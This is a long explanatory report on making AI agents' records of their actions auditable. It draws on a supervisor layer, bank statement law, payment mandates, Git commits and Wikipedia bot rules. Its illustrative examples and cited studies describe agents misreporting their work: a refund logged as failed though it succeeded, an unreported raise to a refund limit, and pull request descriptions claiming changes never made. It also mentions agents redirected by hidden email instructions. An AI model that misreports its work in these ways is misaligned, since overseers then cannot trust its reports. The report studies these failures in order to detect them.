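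In Sterling's example, a system has a budget of $100,000 and two agents, one of which may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount is within the budget, but if the agents act independently, they can spend $105,000 together. The supervisor would accept one proposal and refuse the other. The shop could have the same problem if two agents each refunded the duplicate charge on one order.

The supervisor writes exactly one log entry for each proposal it accepts, refuses or passes on to a person, with the reason for any refusal or referral. Nothing else adds to the log, and nobody can edit an entry afterward. Sterling proves mathematically that the rules hold whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker controls them, and that the log records every decision.

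The proofs hold only if the surrounding software works, and Sterling recommends a separate layer of monitoring because real programs have bugs. The proofs also can't show that the rules are right. If the shop's rules covered only refund limits, the supervisor would accept the merge and log it as approved, although the owner had never agreed to it. The owner could add a rule that every change must match an open ticket, but somebody would have to write the ticket precisely enough for a program to check.

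Sterling leaves it to the surrounding software to record outside signals accurately, so an "approved" entry for order 7802 would show only that the refund was within the rules.

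## Bank and card statements: records the customer is expected to check

A bank statement goes to the account holder, who usually has no training in checking records, whereas change tickets and decision records are for administrators and auditors. In the United States, account holders can lose money by not checking their statements, but the law also sets out what the bank must do in return.

### The balance as a check for missing lines

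If the payment provider takes refunds straight out of the shop's bank account, the statement might look like this:

| Date | Description | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Opening balance | | $1,000.00 |
| March 9 | Refund, order 7731 | −$48.00 | $952.00 |
| March 9 | Refund, order 7802 | −$20.00 | $932.00 |
| March 31 | Closing balance | | $932.00 |

The owner can check the statement by confirming that the opening balance plus money in, minus money out, equals the closing balance. Here, $1,000 − $48 − $20 = $932. If the bank left out the $20 refund on order 7802, the lines would add up to $952, and the owner could tell from the $20 gap that a payment of that size was missing. The same check exposes the error in the agent's record, because the agent logged the refund as failed, which implies a balance of $952.

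The check misses a payment to the wrong person, because the sum doesn't change. It also misses two omitted lines if one is a deposit and the other a payment of the same size. And it fails if the closing balance is calculated only from the listed lines, because the two will then agree whatever is missing. Wolters Kluwer's *Periodic Statements*, a compliance guide for banks, explains that the balances on a consumer's statement must include all activity on the account, so a bank can't calculate them from electronic transfers alone. An agent's summary that counts only the calls in its own log will likewise agree with the log even when calls are missing.

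Customer records have no balance, but the shop could use totals in a similar way. A merge should reduce the number of customers by one and leave the number of orders and the sum of all loyalty points unchanged. If the agent reports one merge and the shop has three fewer customers, two deletions are missing from the report. Totals wouldn't reveal an overwritten address, though, because it changes none of them.

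Comparing fingerprints of the data would reveal any change the agent didn't report. The shop could copy the customer table before the job, have a program apply the agent's reported changes to the copy, and compare the copy's fingerprint with that of the live table. The same method works for a folder of files. Unlike the bank balance, a fingerprint doesn't show the size of the error, so after a mismatch the program would have to compare the tables row by row. Changes that employees made during the job would also cause a mismatch unless the shop recorded them too. For emails, the nearest equivalent is to compare the mail service's count of sent messages before and after the job.

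### Copies in several hands

The refund on order 7802 appears in the payment provider's list, the shop's bank statement and the customer's card statement. The shop can alter its own books but not the customer's statement. The parties also have opposing interests, so an error that benefits one gives another a reason to object.

US rules use these copies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* covers disputes over purchases at a store's card terminal. The bank must verify the information it received about the purchase, and it may ask the merchant for a copy of the sales receipt to check the amount. If the customer asks for documents, the bank must provide them in an understandable form, for example by printing data from magnetic tape and explaining any codes, a standard that few of the logs described so far would meet.

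Nobody outside the shop has a record of the merge. The customer may have kept the confirmations for orders 7412, 7563 and 7698, which would show that she placed them but not which account they were moved to. The shop could email her a list of the accounts it combined and the orders it moved, so that she has a copy the shop can't change.

### What the law asks of the account holder

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a set of model laws that US states enact with small variations. Section 4-406 covers checks and similar payment documents. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Customer's Duty to Discover and Report Unauthorized Signature or Alteration* contains the current uniform text. Under that text, a statement gives enough information about a check if it shows the check's number, amount and date of payment. It doesn't have to name the payee, so customers may need their own notes to recognize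 a check. Whoever keeps the paid checks must be able to supply legible copies for seven years. New Hampshire also requires the bank to provide at least 10 copies per statement for free, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Customer's Duty to Discover and Report Unauthorized Signature or Alteration*.

In return, the customer must examine the statement with reasonable promptness. If she should reasonably have discovered a forged signature or altered check from it, she must promptly notify the bank.

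Suppose the shop's bookkeeper forges the owner's signature on a check for $200. The bank sends a statement listing it on March 1. On April 10 the bank pays a second forged check, for $300, and on May 1 the owner reports both. She can still claim the $200 unless the bank proves that her delay caused it a loss, perhaps because the bookkeeper has since spent the money. She normally can't claim the $300, because the same person forged both checks and the bank paid the second after she'd had a reasonable time, at most 30 days, to report the first.

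If the owner proves that the bank was careless too, and that this substantially contributed to the loss, the two share the $300 according to how much each contributed. New York still has an older text, which the New York State Senate's *Customer's Duty to Discover and Report Unauthorized Signature or Alteration* (2014) reproduces:

| Question | Uniform text, as in Minnesota | Older text, as in New York |
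|---|---|---|
| How long does the customer have before later forgeries by the same person become her loss? | A reasonable time, at most 30 days | A reasonable time, at most 14 days |
| What if the bank was careless too? | They share the loss | The bank can't rely on her delay |
| When does the claim end regardless of anyone's care? | After one year | After one year, or three for a forged indorsement, the signature that passes a check to someone else |

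The deadlines run from the day the bank sends the statement or makes it available, even if the customer never opens it. BankersOnline's *UCC*, a 2003 training article for bankers, discusses a customer who hadn't opened his statements for over a year and then found many forged checks. The article calls it very doubtful that the bank owes him anything. It also says that banks may shorten the reporting period by agreement, within reason, and that 10 days had become the industry standard. A customer could lose a claim under a deadline that appears only in the account agreement.

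### Regulation E

Electronic payments from personal accounts have stronger protection. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit card, cash machine and other electronic transfers. They apply only to accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so they protect the shop's customers but not the shop's business account.

A consumer has 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report an error on it, according to *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025), an article for banks by a Federal Reserve specialist. Errors include unauthorized payments, wrong amounts and transfers missing from the statement, so a consumer can report an incomplete record even if she hasn't lost any money.

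The bank must start investigating promptly and can't first demand a police report. It has 10 business days to finish, or 45 calendar days if it credits the disputed amount to the customer's account in the meantime. The 45 days become 90 for debit card purchases at a merchant. The bank must correct an error within one business day of finding it. If the customer says a payment was unauthorized, the bank has the burden of proving that it was authorized.

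How much she can lose depends on when she reports, as Benton's companion article, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2025), explains:

| When she reports | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card is lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing an unauthorized payment | $500 |
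| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for payments within the 60 days, and all later ones until she reports |
| Within 60 days of the statement, if no card or code was involved | Nothing |

In one of Benton's examples, a thief steals a debit card on January 1 and the consumer learns of it the same day. The thief takes $100 on January 2 and $600 on January 6. The bank sends a statement on January 30, the thief takes another $400 on April 10, and the consumer reports the theft on April 11. She is liable for $500 of the January losses and all $400 from April, a total of $900. The bank can charge her for the April loss only if it shows that an earlier report would have prevented it.

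The bank can't hold her liable for more than these amounts even if she was careless, for example by writing the PIN on the card. It must also extend the deadlines if she was in the hospital or on a long trip. It can't hold her liable at all unless it had told her the liability rules and how to report a problem. In practice, she may lose less, since card networks generally promise zero liability for unauthorized debit card payments, with some exceptions.

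According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, Federal Reserve examiners have found banks misapplying the limits on consumer liability. If a consumer misses the 60-day deadline for reporting an error, the bank doesn't have to follow the investigation procedure, but it still has to apply those limits before charging the consumer for an unauthorized payment.

UK law gives more weight to the customer's conduct than Regulation E does. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), published by Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for merchants, cites an analysis under which UK payment providers usually bear the loss from unauthorized payments unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A consumer who is very careless with her PIN could therefore do worse in the UK.

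### Should users of agents have a duty to check?

Both US rules shift part of the risk to the customer. This is fair because the law also sets what a statement contains, how long the customer has to report a problem, and what the bank must do when she reports one. Section 4-406 limits her duty to what she should reasonably have discovered from the statement, so she has no such duty for a payment the statement omits.

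There is a good case for a similar duty on people who use agents. Suppose a shop's agent merges duplicate customers every week, and its first report lists the merge of 118 into 104 with the reason "same phone number". The owner says nothing for two months, and the agent merges thirty more pairs by the same faulty rule. Under section 4-406, a customer who doesn't report a forgery in time can bear the loss from later forgeries by the same person. A similar rule seems reasonable here, since one message from the owner would have prevented the later mistakes. With a deadline for reporting errors, the agent's supplier would also know when it may delete old logs. If the reporting period began only once the owner had received an adequate record, the supplier would have a reason to write one.

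The main argument against it is that the reader may not know enough. An account holder knows whether she signed a check, but the shop owner can't tell from "same phone number" that the two customers are colleagues who share an office line. The record may also be poor, since agents often write their own reports, and in the study by Jiang and colleagues more than half of the agents' replies were unusable. A supplier that could shift its losses to users who failed to object would profit from long, obscure reports that few people would read. Remedies are weaker too, because a bank can put $200 back in an account, but nobody can withdraw an email that a customer has read.

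Past experience also supports setting the supplier's duties first. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 limits on consumers' liability with giving them the confidence to adopt electronic payments.

It therefore makes sense to require users to check a short list of payments or other changes that the receiving systems have confirmed, if users have a fixed period to object and the supplier must reverse or pay for its mistakes. It makes little sense to require this for a general log of tool calls. The supplier should remain responsible for anything missing from the list and for errors the user couldn't have recognized from it.

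### When a consumer's agent pays

A statement shows how much an agent spent and where. But a bank may not see what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference.

Suppose a consumer lets an agent use her debit card to buy running shoes for up to $80, and it spends $240. Under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, if a consumer gives another person her card with permission to use it, and that person exceeds the permission, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make payments. If this applies to agents, she would have no claim against the bank for the $240 even if she read her statement the day it arrived, and telling the bank would protect her only from further purchases.

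Sources disagree about how clear the law is when a consumer gives her credentials to an AI agent. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert by the law firm Goodwin published on Mondaq, calls the question between consumer and bank largely settled, because a user who hands over credentials is responsible whether the recipient is a human or an AI. Chargeflow considers it open and found no CFPB guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. The regulation defines a person as a natural person or an organization. Software is neither, but the company running the agent is an organization. Even if the agent doesn't count as a person, the consumer may gain nothing, since the payment could then count as her own.

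Credit cards protect her somewhat more. According to the alert on Mondaq, a payment counts as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. But she can dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss. A business has less protection. If the shop and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure for payment orders and the bank follows it in good faith, an order is generally binding even if it was unauthorized.

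Card networks have filled some of the gaps with their own rules. Chargeflow reports that Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 make the cardholder responsible for the actions of the company that provides the agent. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a vendor's newsletter, quotes the rules as saying "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". American Express has instead promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes it as the only credit card provider that did so as of November 2026.

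Visa also requires an order confirmation to stay available for at least 120 days after processing, which may be too short for a dispute. If an agent pays with a debit card on March 1 and the statement goes out on March 31, the consumer has until May 30 to report an error, and the bank may then take until August 28 to investigate. The confirmation could disappear after June 29, before the investigation ends.

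The law is even less clear about fraud against the agent. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* raises the question of who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent, rather than its user, into paying.

### Signed instructions

Several payment protocols try to add the missing information by attaching the user's signed instructions to the purchase. The best documented is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026. Its 2025 version had an "intent mandate" for the conditions under which an agent may buy and a "cart mandate" for the user's approval of a specific cart. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces these with a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. Each can be open, containing only limits, or closed, specifying one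 purchase.

Suppose the shop owner wants an agent to buy the replacement mug that the shop owes customer 118, for at most $25.00, by Friday. If she won't be present for the purchase, it goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with her limits. A separate screen that no language model controls shows them to her, and she signs. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
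2. The agent finds a mug for $22.00, and the merchant signs the details of the checkout.
3. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a fingerprint of this checkout.
4. The service that holds her card details checks the payment mandate against her limits and releases a payment credential. The merchant checks the checkout mandate. Both use ordinary code for this, not a language model.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts, or signed refusals.

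If the owner is present, she sees the final checkout and signs the closed mandates herself.

In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the fingerprints and checks that the receipts, the mandates and the checkout refer to each other. A match shows what the customer approved and what the merchant accepted, but not whether the purchase was what she meant. For example, if her limits didn't mention color, every check would pass even if the agent bought a blue mug to replace her broken red one. The agent also drafts the mandates from its own understanding of the task, so the customer has to notice any misunderstanding before she signs.

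An open mandate could also lead to several purchases if the agent used it more than once. AP2 prohibits the agent from presenting another mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so merchants and card networks shouldn't rely on the agent to obey this rule and would need their own way to recognize a used mandate.

Nobody automatically has the whole record. According to the specification, the agent or the merchant may be able to supply the checkout mandate, while the payment mandate may come from the agent, the card service, the network or the payment processor. The user isn't listed as a source for either mandate, so she depends on her agent for a copy, whereas a bank must send its customer a statement or make one available. For privacy, the agent shows each party only the limits it needs to check, so a bank with the payment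 mandate might see the $25.00 limit and the price but not what the agent bought. AP2 suggests that an automated way to request the checkout mandate would be useful, but leaves this, retention periods and the dispute process outside the specification.

Other protocols cover parts of the same problem. UCP is a shopping protocol by Google, Shopify and others. Its *AP2 Mandates* says that companies store mandates as evidence of consent and may need to verify them months later. Chargeflow describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, announced in March 2026, as a tamper-resistant record linking a user's identity, instructions and the resulting action. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants identify agents. A verified agent may still exceed its instructions, so identifying it wouldn't be enough to settle the dispute over the running shoes.

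Signed instructions also need a place in the dispute process. TinyFish found no field for a mandate's contents in the public dispute guides, and no reason code specific to agents at Visa or Mastercard. A bank employee who reviews the running shoe purchase may therefore never see the $80 limit. Until that changes, the consumer's best protection may be her own copy of the instructions. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises shoppers to keep their instructions to the agent, spending limits, purchase approvals and receipts.

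## Version control commits: a computed diff with an author's explanation

When software developers commit a change in Git, they write a message explaining it, and Git can compute what changed. The reader can check part of the explanation against the diff, because Git computes the diff independently of the message. This is probably the closest existing model for an agent's change record.

### What a commit contains

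Developers call a saved change in Git a commit. Suppose the shop keeps its refund software in a Git repository, a folder of files with its history, and the owner asks a coding agent to fix how the software rounds refunds. With invented values, the commit could contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The state of every tracked file, including `refunds.py` |
| Parent | 3f9a…, the hash of the previous commit |
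| Author | The shop's agent, Monday 11:40 |
| Committer | The owner, Monday 11:52 |
| Message | "Round refunds to the nearest cent and add a test" |
| Hash | 8c21…, a fingerprint of everything above |

A Git commit lists an author, who made the change, and a committer, who added it to the history. They differ here because the owner applied the agent's work herself. Git takes both names from settings on the computer, so anyone can enter somebody else's name.

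The author doesn't write the diff. Git computes it by comparing the snapshot with the parent's snapshot:

```
refunds.py
- refund = charge
+ refund = round(charge, 2)
- MAX_REFUND = 50
+ MAX_REFUND = 500
```

The rounding in the diff matches the commit message. However, the diff contains no test, and the message doesn't mention that the largest allowed refund has gone from $50 to $500. The owner can find both problems without knowing anything about the agent, because the version control system computed the diff and the agent wrote only the message.

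This check covers what changed, not why. If the message had added "because the payment provider rejects fractions of a cent", the owner would have to look up the provider's rules to confirm it. The owner also can't tell from the diff whether the higher limit was a slip or a deliberate choice.

### Undoing, attributing and rewriting

A developer can undo a commit by reverting it, which adds a new commit with the opposite changes and leaves the original in the history. If somebody has since edited the same lines, Git usually stops so that a person can resolve the conflict. A careful undo tool for the customer merge would do the same.

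Git's blame feature shows which commit last changed each line of a file. If an employee wondered in a year why refunds could reach $500, blame would lead her to a commit about rounding. Blame can also mislead when somebody reformats a file, because it then attributes every reformatted line to that person.

A signature is stronger evidence of origin than a typed name, because only someone with the private key can make it. It doesn't make the commit message accurate, and an agent that can use the owner's key can sign as her.

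Each commit's hash covers its parent's hash, so commits form a hash chain. Git still has commands for rewriting history, and developers use them routinely. Squashing, for example, combines several commits into one. If the agent had raised the limit to $5,000 in one commit and lowered it to $500 in the next, the squashed commit would show only the change from $50 to $500.

Developers share commits by pushing them to a server. A normal push only adds commits to a branch, which is one line of history. A forced push replaces the branch with the sender's version, and any commits missing from that version drop out of the shared history. Colleagues who downloaded the old version can see that the hashes no longer match, but someone who joins later sees only the new history. A team that relies on its history as an audit trail should configure the server to reject forced pushes to the main branch.

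### How often messages explain the change

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, classified 1,597 messages from five popular Java projects by whether they summarized the change and gave a reason for it. On average, about 56% of a project's messages did both, 28% gave only a summary, 12% gave only a reason, and about 4% gave neither, such as messages that read only "Polish". The share that did both ranged from about 42% to 82% across projects.

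The missing reasons are the greater loss, because a reader can usually recover the summary from the diff. Tian and colleagues also classified messages leniently. They accepted obvious reasons, such as those for fixing a typo, and counted a link to a bug report as a reason. Some developers object to such links because the explanation is lost if the link stops working. The researchers also chose active projects where they expected good messages. They cite an earlier study of more than 23,000 projects in which about 14% of messages were empty.

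### Do agents describe their changes accurately?

Agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposal to add commits to a project, with a description for the people who review it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Their program gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

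*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task

Scope measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change, file types measures whether the kinds of file it mentions changed, and task measures whether its wording fits the type of work. The program flagged commits with an overall score below 0.61. The shop's rounding commit might get full marks for scope and task but none for file types, since no test file changed. It would then score 0.6, just low enough to be flagged. Without the words "and add a test", it could score 1, and the program would not flag it despite the raised limit.

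The program flagged 406 descriptions, or 1.7%. On 600 pull requests the researchers labeled by hand, about 74% of its flags were correct, and it found about 55% of the real mismatches. If those rates held for the whole set, roughly 550 descriptions, or 2.4%, would be seriously wrong. This is a loose estimate, because the hand-labeled sample didn't mirror the whole set.

Rates ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The 0.9% rate for Claude Code is based on only two flagged descriptions out of 220.

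The researchers also sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong by the main problem:

| Problem | Share | Equivalent in the rounding commit |
|---|---|---|
| The description includes changes the agent didn't make | 45.4% | The missing test |
| The description omits significant changes | 22.0% | The higher refund limit |
| The description is unfinished or generic | 18.8% | A message such as "Update code" |

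Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. For Copilot, they accepted only 3.4% of the flagged requests. Some of this gap may come from empty pull requests, which reviewers would reject however honest the description was, rather than from reviewers noticing false descriptions and losing trust. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these agents announced a plan and never carried it out.

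Other studies give a more favorable picture. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Agents' commit messages resembled the code slightly more than people's did (similarity of 0.72 against 0.68), but their pull request descriptions resembled the commits slightly less (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit their diffs, with similarity scores slightly higher than people's.

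These scores measure whether two texts are about the same things, which is a weaker test than whether one accurately describes the other. "Raises the refund limit" and "lowers the refund limit" would score almost the same against the rounding commit. The studies are therefore compatible, since most descriptions by agents are on topic and a small share contain false statements that a similarity score wouldn't reveal.

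### Marking an agent's work

Commits can name an agent in several ways. Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line to the end of the message naming Claude as co-author, so the person remains the author. With Copilot's cloud-based agent, Copilot is the author and the person who set the task is the co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A search for agents in the author field would therefore find Copilot's commits but miss Claude's.

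The marks are optional. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories. Of those made between June 2025 and August 2026, about 6% carried the mark of one of five agents. The true share is higher by an unknown amount. Users can replace Claude Code's line with any text or turn Cursor's off, and the researchers left out OpenAI's Codex because their rules couldn't identify its commits. Microsoft changed Visual Studio Code's default for naming Copilot as co-author in three consecutive releases, so a jump in marked commits could come from a new default rather than from agents writing more code.

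Horikawa and colleagues also removed the marks from agents' commits and tested whether software could still recognize them. Given one commit by an agent and one by a person, their best detector picked out the agent's about 86% of the time. It relied mostly on the message, since the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. When the researchers compared only commits of similar length and size, the figure for Claude Code fell to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

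Agents' commits were also rare in the data, so only a third of the commits that the detector flagged carried an agent's mark. Some of the apparent errors may have been agents' work, though nobody can tell how many, because the researchers counted every unmarked commit as human unless it came from a known bot. In one case, a maintainer closed an unmarked pull request of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion, and the available evidence couldn't settle who was right.

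Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, found that 29.5% of 14,300 commits explicitly credited an AI tool. The rate was 80.5% for commits that involved Claude and 9.0% for those that involved Copilot, a gap probably due largely to the tools' default settings. He collected the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so the sample excludes commits that never mention one. Commits with explicit credit drew 23% more questions than the others but no more hostility.

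When a person copies code from a chat window, nothing automatically marks the commit as AI-assisted. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) looked for agents' co-author lines in 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course and found none. Some students did credit AI in their project descriptions, with sentences such as "the motor code was written with ChatGPT".

Projects have begun to write rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions from popular open-source projects. Disclosure was compulsory in 48.8% of them and explicitly optional in 4.6%, and the rest gave no guidance. The rules conflict with one another:

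| Project | Rule |
|---|---|
| Nextcloud | Add an "Assisted-by" line to each commit with AI content, and declare it in the pull request |
| Apache Kafka | Add "Co-Authored-By", "Generated-by" or a similar line to the commit |
| Keras | Disclose AI use in the pull request description |
| Requests | Remove any co-author line for a language model and take full ownership of the code |

The rule for Requests makes sense if a co-author line implies shared responsibility, since an agent can't answer for a fault. But it also removes the information that an agent took part. An "Assisted-by" line keeps that information by naming the tool without making it an author. The Linux kernel recently stopped requiring model names, to avoid giving software companies free advertising. Without those names, it would be harder for an investigator to find every change made with a faulty model.

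Of the places the policies named for disclosure, 64.7% were pull request descriptions and 26.7% were commit messages. The hosting site stores a pull request description outside the Git history, so the description is lost when somebody copies the repository elsewhere. It also covers all the commits together, including any that a person made. Contributors may not follow the rules, and *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) calls it unclear whether disclosure appears in projects' records.

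Copilot's agent goes furthest in linking a change to its background, because each commit message links to the log of the session that produced it. According to GitHub's *manage and track agents*, the commits are also signed. The commit's hash protects the link but not the log, so the commit would still verify if GitHub deleted or altered the log. Adding a hash of the finished log to the commit would let a reader detect an altered log, though not recover a deleted one.

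### Should the record include the agent's reasoning?

Copilot's session logs include what GitHub calls the agent's "internal reasoning", the text a model generates while working toward an action. Researchers disagree about whether a change record should contain it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus favors recording an agent's reasoning. Its companion report on agents makes auditability one of ten principles, meaning that authorized people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions. The report therefore asks developers to log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning traces, including how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. It also asks for an interface through which users can inspect what the agent did for them, and warns that a detailed log becomes a target for attackers.

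Bindschaedler and colleagues left reasoning out of their Flight Recorder because it can be private and varies between models. It may also expose proprietary information, and a model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

The two positions overlap more than they seem to. The Flight Recorder would capture a plan that the agent proposed and a rule blocked, but not one the model considered and dropped. It would also show that the agent read a document before acting, but not whether the document influenced the action.

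Variation between models matters little to an owner who wants to read one trace from one job. Privacy is a stronger objection, though the shop could delete traces after a few months, as it could with prompts and emails. The shop can't solve the contractual problem. If a provider withholds the reasoning, a record that depends on it will be incomplete.

Even a complete trace raises the question of what it proves. Suppose the agent had explained the merge like this: "Customers 104 and 118 have the same phone number, and one of them asked for a single account. They are the same person, so I will merge them." The owner could check most of it:

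| Part of the explanation | How the owner could check it |
|---|---|
| The phone numbers match | Look at both customers' rows from before the merge |
| One of them asked for a single account | Find the message, and confirm that the agent opened it before merging |
| They are the same person | Ask the customers |
| The agent merged them for this reason | No direct check |

The last part is the agent's own account of its reasons. A language model generates that account as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches whatever produced the tool call. The owner could test the stated reason indirectly by running the agent many times on copies of the data with different phone numbers. If the agent still merged the customers as often, the phone number probably wasn't decisive. A small shop is unlikely to do this for one merge, but a supplier with thousands of merges could.

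A commit message written by a person is also testimony, but a colleague can ask that person about it later. An agent may have no memory of the job and could make up a plausible answer, so an explanation written at the time of the change matters more when it comes from an agent. It can also reveal something the agent didn't mean to report, such as "the test fails above $50, so I will raise the limit".

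It seems best to keep the agent's reasoning if the provider allows it, label it as the agent's own account, and store it apart from the long-term record. No check should depend on the reasoning. Required entries should be ones that software other than the agent can fill in, as Git fills in the diff.

### A diff for a mailbox or a payment account

Git compares only the files that somebody has added to the repository, so the refunds and the email in the shop's original job would leave no trace in its history. If the agent had written a program to issue the refunds and committed it, the diff would show the program but not whether anyone had run it. Git also doesn't record a change that is undone before the next commit.

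The same comparison could work elsewhere if something took a snapshot before and after the job:

| | Mailbox | Payment account |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The messages in each folder, and settings such as automatic forwarding | The balance, and every transaction with its status |
| Diff for the shop's job | One new message in the sent folder | Two new refunds, $48.00 and $20.00 |
| What the diff could miss | A message that the agent sent and then deleted from the folder | A refund that the provider hasn't listed yet |
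| Equivalent of a revert | None, only a correction | A new charge, if the customer agrees |

The diff for a payment account is easy to compute because the provider adds a line for each transaction, and the diff is the new lines. A mailbox is harder because customers write to the shop and employees answer while the agent works. The diff would include their messages too, unless the mail service records which program sent each one. The diff should also include the mailbox settings, because an agent that followed hidden instructions in an email might set up forwarding to an outsider, and a list of sent messages wouldn't show that.

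The harness or another program should take the snapshots, not the agent. The agent's closing report would then serve as the commit message. In the shop, the agent reported one successful refund and one failure, but the payment diff contains two refunds. A program could catch this mismatch by comparing order numbers and amounts. It could also catch a refund that the agent reported but never made, as in Advani's study.

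A refund may take time to appear in the provider's list, so the program should compare again later, perhaps the next day, before it marks the report as confirmed.

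## Wikipedia bots: labels, edit summaries and page histories

Wikipedia computes diffs as Git does, but on pages that almost anyone can read and edit. Its volunteers have also dealt with bots, programs that edit without a person deciding on each change, since the first one appeared in 2002. Their rules for bots cover many of the questions a company faces when it lets an agent change its data.

### The page history

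Every Wikipedia article has a history page that lists its saved versions. With invented entries, the history of an article about a lighthouse might look like this:

| Time | Account | Change in length | Edit summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3, 9:12 | MaraK | +412 | Added the fire of 1911, with a source |
| March 3, 14:40 | CategoryMoveBot | +6 | Renamed a category, approved task 2 |
| March 4, 8:05 | Seagull77 | −2,300 | Fixed a typo |
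| March 4, 8:07 | MaraK | +2,300 | Undid the last edit, which removed a section |

Editors write the edit summary, and the software fills in the rest of the page history entry, including the change in page size. Like a commit message, an edit summary can be missing or false, but "Fixed a typo" next to a loss of 2,300 characters gives a reader a reason to open the diff. The shop's software could likewise print "3 orders moved, 1 customer deleted" next to the agent's "merged duplicate customers".

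Undoing an edit takes little effort. Wikipedia gives some experienced editors a rollback button, which reverses another editor's latest changes with one click. In a discussion in Wikipedia's *Bot policy/Archive 29* (2020), an editor points out that anyone can get the same result from the history page, even without logging in, by restoring an earlier version. The restored text becomes a new version and the bad edit stays in the history, so a mistaken reversal is just as easy to reverse.

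Undoing an edit doesn't correct false text that people have already read or copied. Administrators can also hide a version that contains, for instance, somebody's home address, so the public history isn't strictly append-only.

### How a bot gets permission

Wikipedia's bot policy gives three reasons for treating bots more strictly than people. They can edit much faster, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty one can do severe damage. Anyone who wants to run a bot on the English Wikipedia therefore goes through these steps:

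1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with a name ending in "Bot". The bot may edit only while logged in to that account.
2. The bot's user page identifies the operator's own account. The operator is responsible for the bot's edits, repairs any damage and makes sure that somebody answers questions.
3. The operator files a public request that explains exactly what the bot will do, whether a person assists it, when it runs and how fast.
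4. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, made up of volunteers with programming experience whom the community has accepted for this work, usually authorizes a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits, and anyone may comment.
5. If the group approves the task, a senior editor gives the account the bot flag, a label in Wikipedia's software.

The approval covers only a specific task, so a bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs a new approval to remove deleted files. This resembles a standard change in an IT department, except that Wikipedia archives the request, the objections and the decision in public. Any reader can compare a bot's edits with its request.

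By convention, a bot makes at most twenty edits a minute unless it has explicit approval for more, and it should do non-urgent work slowly enough for people to review. But at twenty edits a minute, a bot makes 1,200 edits an hour, which would take a person ten hours to check at 30 seconds each.

Wikipedia generally doesn't allow unsupervised bots to make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, because a bot can't reliably tell a mistake from an old spelling in a quotation. The community can make exceptions, as it does for bots that reverse vandalism with an error rate it has accepted. Under a similar rule, the shop's agent could not have merged customers 104 and 118 based on a phone number unless a person had checked the merge or the owner had agreed beforehand to accept a certain share of wrong merges.

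Editors have several ways to keep a bot away from a page or stop it altogether:

| Method | Who can use it | Does it work if the bot ignores it? |
|---|---|---|
| A marker in a page's text that asks bots to stay away | Editors of that page | No |
| A stop button or settings page, if the operator has provided one | Usually any editor | No |
| Withdrawing approval after a public discussion | The community | Not by itself, but an administrator can then block the bot |
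| Blocking the account | Any administrator | Yes, because Wikipedia's software refuses its edits |

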